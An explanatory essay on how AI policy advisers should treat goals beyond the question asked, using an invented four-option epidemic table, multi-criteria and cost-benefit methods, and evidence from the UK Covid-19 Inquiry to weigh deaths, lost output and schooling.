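# How AI advisers should handle objectives outside their domain

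## The question, its terms and a worked example

Governments tend to ask an adviser about one goal at a time, but the adviser's proposals tend to affect several. An epidemiologist advising on an epidemic may propose closing schools and shops, which is also advice about education and trade. Officials and politicians have begun to consult artificial intelligence (AI) systems on policy, so these systems are now in the same position. People disagree about how AI systems should handle goals they were not asked about. This disagreement continues two older ones, about how far scientists should go in advising ministers and about how to compare effects as unlike as deaths, money and schooling.

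An official in a health ministry might ask an AI assistant how to cut infections this winter. The assistant might suggest masks, better ventilation, working from home, limits on gatherings, or closing restaurants or schools. Most of these measures work by keeping people apart, but people meet to learn, earn a living and see one another. *Empowering Epidemic Response* (Liu, Liu and Liu, 2026), a review of machine-learning methods for epidemic control, points out that widespread quarantine and lockdown suspend economic activity and restrict freedom of movement. Proposing no restrictions would also disrupt school and work, because an infection that spreads freely empties classrooms and workplaces. Any answer will therefore affect schools, incomes and liberty, even though the official didn't mention them.

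Such a request is realistic. Everyone at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has access to ChatGPT, according to HHS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* of December 2025. HHS also records in the US government's inventory of AI uses that some of its infectious-disease policy staff used an in-house chatbot to assess the national vaccine strategy for 2026–2030. The Institute for Government, a think tank, observes that British ministers who want to learn about a topic can now ask a language model as well as commission an official. Min (2025), in *Sweden's prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*, reported that the prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, turns to the chatbot for a "second opinion" on running the country. An assistant that tells the official which measures to adopt goes beyond the four jobs that *The CRAFT principles for the responsible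 use of large language models* (2026) lists for language models in policymaking: collecting material, interpreting it, synthesising it and drafting text.

The goal in the official's question, fewer infections, is the *domain objective*, the goal that an adviser is asked about or has expertise in. Schooling, income and liberty are *outside objectives*, goals that the advised action affects but that are beyond the adviser's brief or expertise. The *decider* is the person or body that receives the advice, makes the choice and answers for it. When SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, advises the UK government in a crisis, the deciders are ministers.

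Whether a goal is inside or outside the domain depends on the question, so health can also be an outside objective, as in an example from *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought. An aide to a US senator asks an assistant which two or three of about a dozen health bills to prioritise, and wants bills that can pass and will be popular in the senator's state. The domain objective is political. The paper's model answer picks bills by the aide's criteria, then separately notes that a pandemic preparedness bill with little political appeal could matter enormously in another pandemic.

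### Estimating, valuing and recommending

Advice about what to do usually combines three steps. The adviser estimates the effects of each option, weighs those effects against one another, and recommends an option. Suppose an adviser tells a minister to close the schools because it will save 500 lives. The figure of 500 is an estimate, which events or better data could show to be wrong. The adviser has also judged that saving 500 lives matters more than the schooling pupils will lose, and epidemiological data can't refute that judgement. The minister may not notice that the advice contains both an estimate and a value judgement.

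Two advisers can therefore agree on every estimate and still recommend different options because their values differ. They can also hold the same values and disagree because one expects school closures to prevent far more infections than the other does. More research may settle the disagreement about infections but will do little to settle the one about values.

Some official methods give the steps to different people. One is multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), a family of methods that score options on several goals and combine the scores with weights. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) says that subject experts advise on how well each option performs and should not express preferences in that role. "Decision stakeholders" provide the preferences, and the analyst should not rely on their judgement to estimate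 performance. One person may hold both roles, so the guide separates kinds of judgement more than it separates people. The recommendation is the option that a decider would choose, given the performance estimates, if they stayed consistent with the preferences already stated.

### Four options for eight weeks

In this invented example, a country of ten million people faces a winter wave of a dangerous respiratory infection. Its government must choose one policy for the next eight weeks, and its experts agree on the estimates.

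| Option | Deaths | Output lost | School days lost per pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: strict closure | 2,000 | £9bn | 40 |
| B: partial closure, schools mostly open | 4,000 | £5bn | 10 |
| C: partial closure, schools shut | 4,500 | £6bn | 40 |
| D: voluntary measures | 10,000 | £2bn | 5 |

Forty days is every school day in the eight weeks. The lost output under A is £900 per inhabitant, and one inhabitant in a thousand dies under D. Nobody could make estimates this firm in a real epidemic, but fixing them here lets us see what people can still disagree about when the facts are settled.

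Each column is a *criterion*, one of the goals the government uses to compare the options. Lower figures are better in all three columns. Liberty has no column. The options clearly differ in how much they restrict people, but there is no obvious unit for measuring the difference.

Under B, 500 fewer people die than under C, the country loses £1bn less output, and each pupil keeps 30 more days of school. (This could happen if, with schools shut, some parents stop working and some grandparents take over the childcare and catch the infection.) C is a *dominated option*, meaning that another option is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) give the formal version in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*. If f(x) is the list of an option's scores, where lower is better, option x̄ dominates option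 x when no score in f(x̄) is higher than the matching score in f(x) and the two lists differ. Here f(B) is (4,000, 5, 10) and f(C) is (4,500, 6, 40), so the government can drop C without deciding how much a death counts against a day of school.

That conclusion is only as reliable as the list of criteria. *Multi-criteria analysis*, the UK government manual that the 2024 guide replaced, advises asking whether a dominated option has some advantage that the criteria leave out. In the Government Analysis Function's example, a choice of site for a crisis response centre, two of the six options are dominated, but discarding them would be premature because cost is not among the criteria and either might be cheap. In the epidemic table, C might be worth reconsidering if it were much easier to enforce than B and the government cared about that. Adding a column for liberty would probably not change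 the result, since C shuts the schools as well.

A, B and D remain, and none of them dominates another. Moving from A to B leads to 2,000 more deaths but saves £4bn of output and 30 school days per pupil. Moving from B to D leads to a further 6,000 deaths but saves another £3bn and five school days per pupil. Each move is a *trade-off*, a choice in which doing better on one criterion means doing worse on another. As Boresta and colleagues note, any two distinct options left after the dominance check involve a trade-off, so choosing between them requires information about preferences.

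That information usually takes the form of weights. A *weight* is a number for how much a given change on one criterion counts relative to a given change on another, so it depends on the size of those changes. The Government Analysis Function warns against asking people how important each criterion sounds, because they may then give safety, for instance, a very high weight even where the best and worst options hardly differ on it.

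A little algebra shows what weights can and cannot alter. Let d be the weight on one death, y the weight on £1bn of lost output and s the weight on one lost school day per pupil, all of them positive. In the simplest model the total harm of an option is d × deaths + y × output lost + s × school days lost. The differences between options are then:

- C is worse than B by 500d + y + 30s, which is positive whatever the weights.
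- B is worse than A by 2,000d − 4y − 30s, which may be positive or negative.
- D is worse than B by 6,000d − 3y − 5s, which may also be either.

A is the best option if d is large enough to make the second expression positive, D is best if d is small enough to make the third negative, and B is best in between. A government that chooses A over B has in effect judged that 2,000 lives outweigh £4bn and 30 days of every pupil's schooling, even if no one wrote down a weight. According to *Multi-criteria analysis*, nearly all decisions imply some system of weights, though it may be implicit and inconsistent.

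Now suppose that an adviser counts only deaths. A then dominates every other option, with no trade-offs to weigh, so the adviser recommends A. An adviser who counted only output, or only school days, would recommend D for the same reason. B is not the best option on any single criterion, so no adviser with one goal would recommend it.

The policy an epidemic model recommends can change greatly with its objective, even when the model of the disease stays the same. *Ranking the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions to counter COVID-19 in UK universities*, a modelling study, used an optimisation program whose only objective was to minimise infections. The program began by applying every available measure at full strength, from masks to mandatory quarantine, and more than 97% of students and 96% of staff escaped infection in the simulation. In *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention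 Policies with MORL*, Chen and Zilka (2025) trained one program and then varied its priorities. When it had to balance infections against economic disruption, it applied moderate measures, below 3 on a scale that runs to 10. When the priority was to suppress infections, it imposed aggressive restrictions early and eased them as cases fell. When the priority was to minimise economic loss, it imposed no restrictions, which led to several times as many infections and deaths. Chen and Zilka did not calibrate their economic measure to real costs, so the experiment is weak evidence about which policy is best.

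The domain objective can itself be vague. The official asked about infections but the table counts deaths, and the two can call for different measures. *A New Paradigm for Pandemic Preparedness* adds other possible targets, including the number of people who need care at any one time and the number left with long-term harm. Hollingsworth, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Mitigation Strategies for Pandemic Influenza A*, found that the suitable strategy depends crucially on the precise aim, and that national influenza plans rarely stated their aims clearly or ranked conflicting ones. Even since COVID-19, according to *When should lockdown be implemented?*, it often remains unclear how policymakers weigh disease against economic cost in the final decision.

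### Specialised systems and general assistants

"AI adviser" covers two different things. One is a specialised system, built for a particular objective. Greece used such a system, called Eva, during the COVID-19 pandemic to decide which travellers to test at 40 border entry points. Liu and colleagues describe its goal as finding as many infected travellers without symptoms as possible with a limited supply of tests. *EpiWorld* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent research system that puts a language model inside this kind of design. The language model is connected to a learned simulation of how an epidemic responds to interventions, and it searches for the policy that does best on a stated objective. On past COVID-19 and influenza data, the system cut cumulative hospitalisations by about 16% on average across six language models. The objective could be changed, and Memon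 and colleagues mention budgets and equity constraints as possibilities. They also screen proposed measures for proportionality and leave approval to public-health experts. But schooling affects the search only if someone writes it into the objective or the constraints.

Designers of specialised systems sometimes include outside objectives and must then choose the weights. Liu and colleagues describe a lockdown optimiser whose designers gave a weight of 1.0 to each day a region spends in lockdown, 1.0 to each infection and 2.5 to each death. An official who used it would receive advice that already contained those judgements. Liu and colleagues warn that a single total can hide other reasonable trade-offs, especially if the designers chose the weights badly.

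A general assistant, such as ChatGPT, has some information about epidemiology and also about education, labour markets and civil liberties. It has a single domain objective, minimising infections, only because the official's question named one. A human epidemiologist's expertise more or less matches the brief, and a specialised system's matches it almost completely, but a general assistant's goes beyond it. Eva's output leaves out schools because the system has no information about them, whereas an assistant that leaves them out of its reply to the official has plenty.

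Instructions can make a general model more like a specialised one, so the line between the two is not sharp. In *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics*, Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan (2026) prompted a general language model to act as the mayor of a city of one million and set business restrictions every week for most of a simulated year. The prompt stressed both public health and economic activity, and favoured keeping the city open where feasible. It gave no weights, so the model had to decide how to balance them. Adding a short explanation of how epidemics spread led the model to intervene earlier and more strongly, which cut the year's cases by about a third in the simpler of two simulated worlds. The researchers compared the results on total cases, forecasting error and the reduction in transmission. They did not count lost income, so their comparison cannot show whether the model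 balanced health and the economy better or only imposed stricter restrictions.

### Four views of the adviser's job

Four views of what an AI adviser should do about outside objectives have serious support. They differ mainly over who does the valuing.

1. The adviser should pursue the domain objective and leave the outside objectives to other advisers and to the decider, which for an adviser on deaths means recommending A.
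2. The adviser should weigh every cost and benefit, inside its brief and outside it, and recommend whichever option has the best balance, which requires it to put a value on a death and on a day of school.
3. The adviser should set out the options and their trade-offs without a verdict, so that the minister receives the rows for A, B and D and a note on why C is missing.
4. The adviser should ask the minister how much each criterion counts, apply those weights to the estimates, and report which option they favour.

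## The first view: advise on one objective and leave the rest to others

On the first view, an adviser who is asked how to reduce deaths in an epidemic should answer only that question. Economists can advise on output and education specialists on schools, and the minister weighs all their advice. In the worked example, the adviser on deaths recommends option A, strict closure, and expects the finance ministry to argue for something closer to D.

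People who hold this view usually start with competence. An epidemiologist's opinion on how far a closure would slow transmission rests on training and data. The same person's opinion on shop jobs is about as good as anyone's, but a minister may give it the same authority. They also argue that setting deaths against schooling is a value judgement, and that in a democracy voters should be able to remove the people who make it. Hallett (2025), in *Core decision-making and political governance*, her report for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, quotes Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, as saying that "science advisers advise and ministers decide." Boris Johnson, then prime minister, told the Inquiry that by the end of February 2020 he could see that many decisions involved moral and political dilemmas that only elected politicians could settle.

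A less obvious argument for this view is that it avoids double counting. Suppose the adviser on deaths privately thinks that A costs too much, and so recommends B. The minister takes B to be the health experts' ideal, hears the finance ministry object to the £5bn, and settles on D as a compromise. The minister has now counted lost output twice without knowing it, once through the health adviser's recommendation and once through the finance ministry's objection. If the adviser considers only deaths, the minister can combine that advice with advice on other objectives.

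Under this view, ministers must also balance the objectives themselves and admit that they do. British ministers often said that they were "following the science". Alex Thomas, an expert witness on government decision-making, told the Inquiry that politicians used the phrase as a "shield" to hide their part in unpopular decisions. Hallett agrees that the phrase obscured their accountability. She wants a clear public distinction between advisers and decision-makers, partly so that scientists can give their expert view in a protected space.

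### Two attempts to keep to one subject

On 12 May 2020 Anthony Fauci, then the US government's leading infectious-disease scientist, testified to the Senate health committee. Senator Rand Paul argued for reopening schools in the autumn. He said that deaths among children in New York were close to zero and that poor children without a parent able to teach them would learn nothing for a year. He added that Fauci was not the "end-all" and did not get to make the decision alone. Fauci replied that he had never claimed to be, and that other people advised on the need to reopen the economy. "I don't give advice about economic things," he said, or about anything other than public health.

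Few statements of the first view are plainer. Yet earlier in the same hearing Fauci had told Senator Bob Casey that states which reopened too soon risked an outbreak they couldn't control, which could set back the economic recovery as well as cause avoidable deaths. This claim about the economy was reasonable, and a doctor who thinks an outbreak will close the shops again can hardly be expected to keep quiet about it. But Fauci gave an economic argument for caution and none for reopening. On schools, it was Paul, a politician with five minutes to speak, who made the case for schooling. Fauci answered with what doctors were learning about the disease in children, including a rare inflammatory syndrome, and did not address the lost year of learning.

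Two months earlier, a team at Imperial College London had made the same distinction in writing. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), usually known as Report 9, compared mitigation, which would slow the epidemic without stopping it, with suppression, which would push case numbers down and keep them low. With no measures and no change in behaviour, the team's model predicted about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain. The best mitigation package would roughly halve that figure, but patients would still need at least eight times as many critical-care beds as hospitals could provide. Suppression would avoid most of these deaths, but the country would have to keep it up until a vaccine arrived, perhaps for 18 months or more.

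Ferguson and colleagues state early in their paper that they do not consider the ethical or economic implications of either suppression or mitigation. They later conclude that suppression is "the only viable strategy at the current time", and warn in the next sentence that its social and economic effects will be profound. They judged mitigation unviable because it would overwhelm the hospitals and leave some 250,000 people dead, and most readers would probably agree. But they had not tested whether the country could bear suppression, so their analysis supported a narrower conclusion, that suppression was the only strategy that would protect the hospitals. A team that studied only the economy could have ruled out suppression by the same method.

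The modellers could have stopped at their estimates, which were useful without a recommendation. In one set of simulations, restrictions switch on when weekly intensive-care cases pass a threshold and off again when they fall. With every measure in use and a threshold of 60 cases, there were 8,700 deaths over two years, and social distancing was in force 78% of the time. With a threshold of 400, there were 39,000 deaths, and social distancing was in force 71% of the time. A minister could compare the roughly 30,000 lives saved by the lower threshold with the roughly seven extra weeks of restrictions. At the lower threshold, leaving schools and universities open raised deaths from 8,700 to 85,000, assuming that children pass on the virus as much as adults do. To use that figure, the minister would also have needed someone to estimate how closing schools for most of two years affects children.

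### Why two advocates may find more than one neutral investigator

The argument from competence applies to advisers who know one subject. Economists have a separate argument for dividing the work, which holds even when one person could investigate both sides equally well. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) make this argument in *Advocates*, and it helps explain why courts hear opposing lawyers. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) restate and extend the model in *Sequential Advocacy*.

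Suppose that during an epidemic a minister can tighten the rules, loosen them or leave them alone. A good reason to tighten and a good reason to loosen each exist with probability α, independently of each other. If only one exists, the minister should act on it. If both or neither exist, the minister should leave the rules alone.

Investigating one side takes effort worth K, which the minister cannot observe. If a reason exists, the investigator finds evidence of it with probability q, so a search succeeds with probability x = αq. Outsiders can verify the decision but not the quality of the evidence, so the contract has to tie the investigator's pay to the decision.

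The first case is a single neutral investigator, who earns w if the minister changes the rules in either direction and nothing otherwise. Paying for "no change" would reward an investigator who did no work. Once the investigator has searched one side, is it worth searching the other?

- If the first search failed, which has probability 1 − x, a successful second search earns w.
- If the first search succeeded, which has probability x, a successful second search cancels it. The minister leaves the rules alone and the investigator loses w.
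- The second search therefore adds x(1 − x)w − x²w = x(1 − 2x)w to expected pay, and is worth making only if this is at least K.

When x is one half or more, the expression is zero or negative, and no reward of this kind will lead the investigator to search both sides. When x is smaller, the reward must be at least K/[x(1 − 2x)].

Suppose the minister now hires two advocates. One earns w only if the minister tightens the rules, and the other earns w only if the minister loosens them. Each is paid when their own search succeeds and their rival's fails, so each will search if x(1 − x)w is at least K. A reward of K/[x(1 − x)] is enough, and on average it exactly covers the advocate's effort.

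Two advocates can be much cheaper than one neutral investigator. If each search costs £10,000 of effort and succeeds 40% of the time, the neutral investigator needs a prize of £125,000 and collects £60,000 on average for £20,000 of work. The two advocates need prizes of about £41,700 each and together collect £20,000 on average, so the minister gets the same evidence for a third of the price.

If two advocates work at the same time and one finds evidence early, the best the other can achieve is a decision to leave the rules unchanged. The minister then has to pay for that result too, or the second advocate will stop looking. Beniers and colleagues show that it can cost less to have the advocates work in turn, as when a spending ministry makes its case for a budget and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. However, this makes the decision slower or less informed, and delay is harmful in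 an epidemic.

The model also assumes that advocates cannot forge or hide evidence. Real advisers can leave things out, but having advisers with opposing aims may help with that too. Beniers and colleagues describe a 1986 model by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts in which some deciders don't ask why an adviser is silent on a point. These deciders know only what they are told, and they are more likely to learn all the relevant facts when their advisers want different things.

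All of this requires both advocates. If the minister hires only the advocate for tightening, that advocate's successes will tighten the rules even where there is a good reason to loosen them, because nobody will have looked for that reason.

### The missing counterpart in the United Kingdom

The British government had an advocate for at most one side. Hallett finds that the remits of SAGE and its modelling sub-group did not extend to the economic consequences of infection or of control measures. The government set up no equivalent body for economics and relied mainly on the Treasury, its finance ministry. From June 2020 Johnson attended a briefing on the state of the economy every three or four weeks, but he did not get estimates of how it would fare under the different options.

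Clare Lombardelli, then the Treasury's chief economic adviser, told the Inquiry that her department had modelled some individual decisions, such as how closing schools would affect parents' ability to work. It had no estimate of the jobs or economic activity that would be lost with a lockdown or without one, and officials did not think they could produce such estimates. Estimating the losses from a lockdown requires a comparison with an economy in which infections are rising and people are changing their habits anyway, and nobody could say how much those habits would change. The Welsh Government's chief economist gave a similar reason for not attempting full cost-benefit analyses. The difficulty was real, but the Treasury could have done more to reduce it. Hallett notes that it did not use SAGE's sub-group on behaviour. Other witnesses thought a model combining epidemiology and economics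 was possible, and she recommends trying to develop one.

In September 2020 ministers considered a short "circuit breaker" lockdown. A briefing paper advised the chancellor, the minister in charge of the Treasury, to "push back strongly". It called the economic effect of a circuit breaker "catastrophic" and "severe", but did not analyse the economic effect of going without one. This is as one-sided as counting only deaths. In the worked example, it would be like listing £9bn of lost output under A and leaving the entry for D blank, although a winter wave with only voluntary measures also costs money.

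Johnson was still dissatisfied in late October, seven months after the first lockdown began. In notes on a strategy paper, he asked what the government achieved by "smashing up the economy" if it had no idea how often it would have to do so again. He also asked to see "some SERIOUS economic analysis".

Officials had discussed an economic version of SAGE in June 2020 but dropped the idea because they thought the Treasury already had the necessary skills. Hallett calls that confidence misplaced. Dominic Cummings, then Johnson's adviser, told the Inquiry that senior Treasury officials repeatedly resisted policies without offering a serious quantitative alternative. Cummings is not a neutral witness, but Lombardelli's evidence supports his main point. Ben Warner, another Downing Street adviser, called the lack of economic modelling "the biggest absence throughout the pandemic".

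The devolved governments did only somewhat better. Scotland adopted a "four harms" framework that considered economic harm alongside harm to health, and Wales set up a socio-economic group in July 2020 that concentrated on the medium and long term. Northern Ireland had no formal structure for economic advice. Its economy minister, Diane Dodds, said there was "no impartial counterbalance" to the medical and scientific advice, though she was content with the expertise available to her own department. Hallett found little evidence that substantial economic modelling reached decision-makers in any of the four nations, and concluded that this made it harder for them to weigh one harm against another.

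The public saw even less of the advice from outside SAGE. The government began to publish SAGE's papers in March 2020 and its minutes in May, but kept the economic advice private. Scientists stood beside ministers at press conferences, but the government modeller Angela McLean pointed out to the Inquiry that nobody was there to represent other kinds of evidence.

The UK Government (2026) responded in March 2026 to the Inquiry's 19 formal recommendations, none of which covered the Treasury's modelling. It promised neither new Treasury modelling nor an economic counterpart to SAGE. On the recommendation to publish technical advice, it said that it would try to publish SAGE's papers as soon as practicable, and that its revised crisis manual explains how to consider technical advice, including advice on economic factors. It declined to make assessments of the effect on children's rights compulsory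 in England, saying they might become a mechanical exercise. It did point to a new pandemic strategy that commits officials to studying the indirect effects of control measures on all sectors. This work could produce the missing estimates, but the strategy does not specify who would present them to a minister in the first week of an emergency. The Inquiry is examining the economic response separately and has not yet reported on it.

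### "Infinite value"

Critics of the first view think the problem starts earlier, with how specialising affects a specialist's judgment. They often cite Francis Collins, who directed the US National Institutes of Health until the end of 2021. In July 2023, at an event held by Braver Angels, a group that brings together Americans of opposing politics, Collins described a narrow public-health mindset. He said people with this mindset attach "infinite value" to stopping the disease and saving a life, and "zero value" to whether their advice disrupts lives, ruins the economy or keeps children out of school. He said many of those who made the recommendations had thought this way, and called it a mistake.

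In the worked example's algebra, Collins was describing an adviser who sets y and s, the weights on output and schooling, to zero. He can't have meant "infinite" literally. Option A still leaves 2,000 people dead, and an official who put infinite value on a life would have to prefer any harsher policy that saved one more of them, whatever it did to output and schooling. But his remark does expose a weakness in the first view. An adviser who leaves out output and schooling because somebody else will consider them, as the first view recommends, gives the same advice as one who thinks they don't matter. A minister can't tell from the advice which kind of adviser gave it, and if Collins is right, some advisers had stopped noticing the difference themselves.

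Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, political scientists at Princeton, make a broader version of this criticism in *In Covid's Wake* (2025). They argue that planners had written before the pandemic that the evidence for many of these restrictions was doubtful, and had warned of their costs. Governments adopted the restrictions anyway, without weighing benefits against costs, and scientists, journalists and universities treated dissent as a moral failing instead of examining it. Macedo and Lee also report that US states with stricter rules did not have clearly lower COVID-19 death rates before vaccines arrived. This comparison is weaker than their account of how governments decided, because states often tightened their rules when an outbreak was already bad, and people in states with loose rules also stayed home by choice. Similar death rates therefore do not show that the rules had no effect.

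The Inquiry nonetheless judged the UK's lockdown of March 2020 justified. It thought ministers had by then left themselves no acceptable alternative, given the number of deaths their advisers expected without a lockdown. It also thought that earlier and lighter measures might have made the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary. Macedo and Lee's objection to the original decisions also applies to this verdict. If nobody had estimated the cost of a lockdown or of going without one, the Inquiry had no figure to weigh against the large number of expected deaths. Critics can add that the largest figure, 510,000 deaths, assumed that nobody would change their behaviour unprompted, which Ferguson and colleagues themselves called unlikely.

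These objections weaken the verdict but don't overturn it. When two options differ by 200,000 deaths or more, a minister may not need a precise estimate of the harm a lockdown would do, because only enormous harm would change the choice. But somebody still has to work out how much harm that is, and whether a lockdown of many months might cause it. Economists later tried to do this in cost-benefit studies, with widely differing results, but ministers had no such figure in March 2020.

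### Whether the specialists were at fault

Defenders of the first view can accept nearly all of this and reply that SAGE fulfilled its remit, but the government failed to provide an equally capable source of economic advice. It would make little sense to ask virologists to improvise that advice. The remedy is to provide the missing source, as Hallett recommends when she asks the Treasury to prepare full economic modelling for future pandemics.

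One episode strongly supports this view. In January 2021 departments received a simple "toy model" of an epidemic, meant to teach officials how infections spread. The Treasury modified it, and McLean and Warner worried that officials would use the result to make decisions. McLean, who had already found serious flaws in another Treasury model, wrote that she had no confidence in the department's ability "to hack a simple, sensible model". Epidemiologists would presumably make comparable mistakes if they tried to do economists' work.

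The reply is less convincing because the absence of an economic counterpart was no secret. Officials were discussing an economic SAGE within three months of the first lockdown, and anyone who regularly advised ministers could see what advice ministers were and were not receiving. The case for leaving the economy to others depends on someone else advising on it. A specialist who knows that nobody is, and still calls a policy the only viable one, can foresee that ministers will treat a partial answer as a complete one. The specialist doesn't have to produce economic estimates, but does seem obliged to tell the minister directly, each time, that half of the analysis is missing.

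The other is that the estimates do not divide as neatly as the expertise. Under the first view, health advisers estimate deaths, economists estimate output, and the minister applies the weights. But the output lost under voluntary measures depends on how many people fall ill or stay at home from fear, which is partly a question for epidemiologists, and deaths depend on whether people can afford to stay away from work. Even within health, Ferguson and colleagues warned that closing schools could harm hospitals by keeping staff at home. Option C in the worked example was worse than B on every criterion for a reason of this kind. The Treasury's circuit-breaker paper, the work of one side alone, had no estimate for the alternative, and the Treasury could not have produced a good one without the epidemiologists' help. A second body of specialists would therefore not have been enough unless the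 two had built their estimates together. Elizabeth Lloyd, chief of staff to Scotland's first minister, told the Inquiry that even in Scotland, teams working on economic harm and on COVID-19 did not always seem to hear each other.

The UK's experience supports a limited version of the first view. Specialists can keep to their own objective when capable counterparts cover the others, the two sides share their estimates, and a minister weighs them openly. The British government met none of these conditions reliably.

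### A user with one assistant

Some users do meet these conditions. The health official from the previous section has colleagues in other ministries, and the minister will hear from several of them before deciding. An assistant that advises this official only on infections may do no harm, and the double-counting argument is a reason to prefer it.

Many users have no one else to raise the other objectives. For example, the head of a small school might ask an assistant how to stop an outbreak of flu. "Close for two weeks" may be the right answer to that question, but no education ministry will comment on it before the head acts. The head can raise some of the other concerns, such as exams and which parents can't take time off, but may not think of the grandparents who will look after the children and catch the infection, or of a legal duty to provide lessons. The assistant may know more about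 these matters than the user, who may take its silence to mean that there is nothing else to consider. Milgrom and Roberts's trusting decider is in the same position, with no second party to supply what the first leaves out.

The arguments for the first view also change when the adviser is a general assistant. The argument from accountability still holds, because voters cannot remove a language model. The argument from competence is much weaker, because an assistant that can discuss epidemics can usually discuss schools about as well. (This does not apply to a system built only to control epidemics, whose objective may not include schooling.) *Advocates* is also less applicable. It assumes an investigator who finds the second search burdensome and loses money when it succeeds, whereas an assistant can look at both sides in seconds and earns no fee from the user's decision. Training could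 still make an assistant favour tidy answers over conflicting ones, but that would be a reason to correct the training.

A user could recreate the two advocates by opening a second conversation and asking for the best case against closing. This takes little effort and is probably worth doing, but the user has to suspect that such a case exists. Two conversations with one model are also a weaker check than two lawyers, because both will tend to have the same gaps. Governments face a larger form of this problem. If the health and finance ministries consult the same model, both can pass the same mistake to the minister, and it will look like independent agreement.

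An assistant that follows the first view can still help the user who has no one else to ask. Ferguson and colleagues said in one sentence what they had left out. An assistant that advises the head to close the school could do the same, and could avoid calling closure the only option.

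## The second view: weigh every cost and benefit and recommend

On the second view, the adviser should estimate every important effect of each option, put the effects on one scale and recommend the option with the best total. The head of a small school who asks an assistant about a flu outbreak may act on the first answer, so on this view that answer should already account for exams, parents' jobs and grandparents' health as well as infections. In the worked example, this adviser might recommend B, the partial closure.

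The main argument for this view is that somebody has to combine the effects, because a government can adopt only one policy at a time. If the advisers don't do it, the minister will do it by instinct, and may be swayed most by the last meeting. Someone with only an hour to decide may also need an answer more than a set of briefings. Other people can also check a written calculation, which they can't do with a minister's overall impression. A critic who thinks the adviser undervalued schooling can find the figure, change it and see whether the recommendation changes too.

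The British government already asks its officials to work this way on ordinary spending and regulation. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), its manual for comparing options, tells officials to count effects on the whole of UK society, including those outside their own department's remit, and to finish with one preferred option. They then present that option to politicians, who decide. An adviser who follows the second view can therefore leave the decision to others, but must say how much a death counts against a day of school. People who reject the view usually object to that requirement.

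### How the method works

The usual method is *cost-benefit analysis*, which converts all the effects of an option into money and adds them up. The analyst begins with what would happen if the government did nothing new, then estimates how each option would change that. Effects in later years count for somewhat less than effects today. The result, the net present social value, is the benefits minus the costs.

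When an effect has no market price, HM Treasury prefers to infer one from behaviour, for instance by comparing the prices of houses near parks with those of similar houses elsewhere. Failing that, analysts can ask people in surveys what they would pay, though the answers are often biased or inconsistent.

For deaths, official analysts use the *value of a statistical life*, which British officials call the value of a prevented fatality. It is the sum assigned to preventing one expected death. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay £200 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year. Together they would pay £2m, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is £2m. None of them has put a price on their own certain death or anyone else's. According to the manual, leaving this value out would in effect treat safety as worth nothing.

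This figure is the same for a death at 30 and a death at 90. Health services generally want to distinguish between the two, so they count *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs). A QALY is one year of life in full health. Two people who each gain a year at half of full quality also gain one QALY between them, as the Regulatory Policy Committee explains in *How should Government choose between different life-saving policy options* (2025). The committee, which scrutinises the British government's assessments of new regulations, gives a recent example. When the health department considered raising the legal age for buying tobacco, it valued the health gains at £417m, using £70,000 per QALY.

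The committee also lists objections to QALYs. They can undervalue treatment for disabled or older people who may never reach full health, and their quality ratings come from surveys or models rather than from the patients concerned. In an epidemic, a QALY count gives less weight to the death of someone with a chronic illness than to the death of a healthy person of the same age.

A newer unit, the *wellbeing-year*, covers more than health. The OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom* defines it as a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a 0–10 scale, for one year. The standard British value is £13,000 in 2019 prices, the midpoint of a range from £10,000 to £16,000. According to HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal*, the lower end is meant to be consistent with the official value of a QALY, and the upper end comes from research on what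 people would pay for greater life satisfaction. In principle, analysts can use this unit to value loneliness, boredom or loss of freedom, which have no market price.

### Pricing the worked example

To add up the table of policies, the adviser needs two prices. Suppose the country has 1.5 million pupils, and each lost school day costs £100 per pupil. Each day of closure then costs £150m. Under A, strict closure, pupils lose 40 days, worth £6bn. With £9bn of lost output, the costs other than deaths come to £15bn. The same sum gives £6.5bn for B, partial closure with schools mostly open, and £2.75bn for D, voluntary measures. (C is already out, because B dominates it.)

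The recommendation now depends on the price of a death:

- B costs £3.75bn more than D and prevents 6,000 more deaths, so B is better than D if preventing a death is worth more than £0.625m.
- A costs £8.5bn more than B and prevents 2,000 more deaths, so A is better than B if preventing a death is worth more than £4.25m.

Official figures fall on both sides of both thresholds. NICE, the body that decides which new medicines the health service in England should pay for, has raised its standard limit from £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY to £25,000 to £35,000. If each person who dies loses ten QALYs, the new range values a death at £0.25m to £0.35m, and the £70,000 per QALY that the health department used for tobacco values it at £0.7m. Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), puts the cost of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*,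 updated in November 2026. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2m, or roughly £10m.

| Value of preventing one death | Total cost of A | Total cost of B | Total cost of D | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0.3m (ten QALYs at £30,000, within the NICE range) | £15.6bn | £7.7bn | £5.8bn | D |
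| £0.7m (ten QALYs at £70,000) | £16.4bn | £9.3bn | £9.8bn | B |
| £2.26m (HSE) | £19.5bn | £15.6bn | £25.4bn | B |
| £10m (US Department of Transportation, rounded) | £35.0bn | £46.5bn | £102.8bn | A |

Four advisers could therefore use the same estimates and method, each take their price from a respectable official source, and make no arithmetic mistakes, yet between them recommend all three policies.

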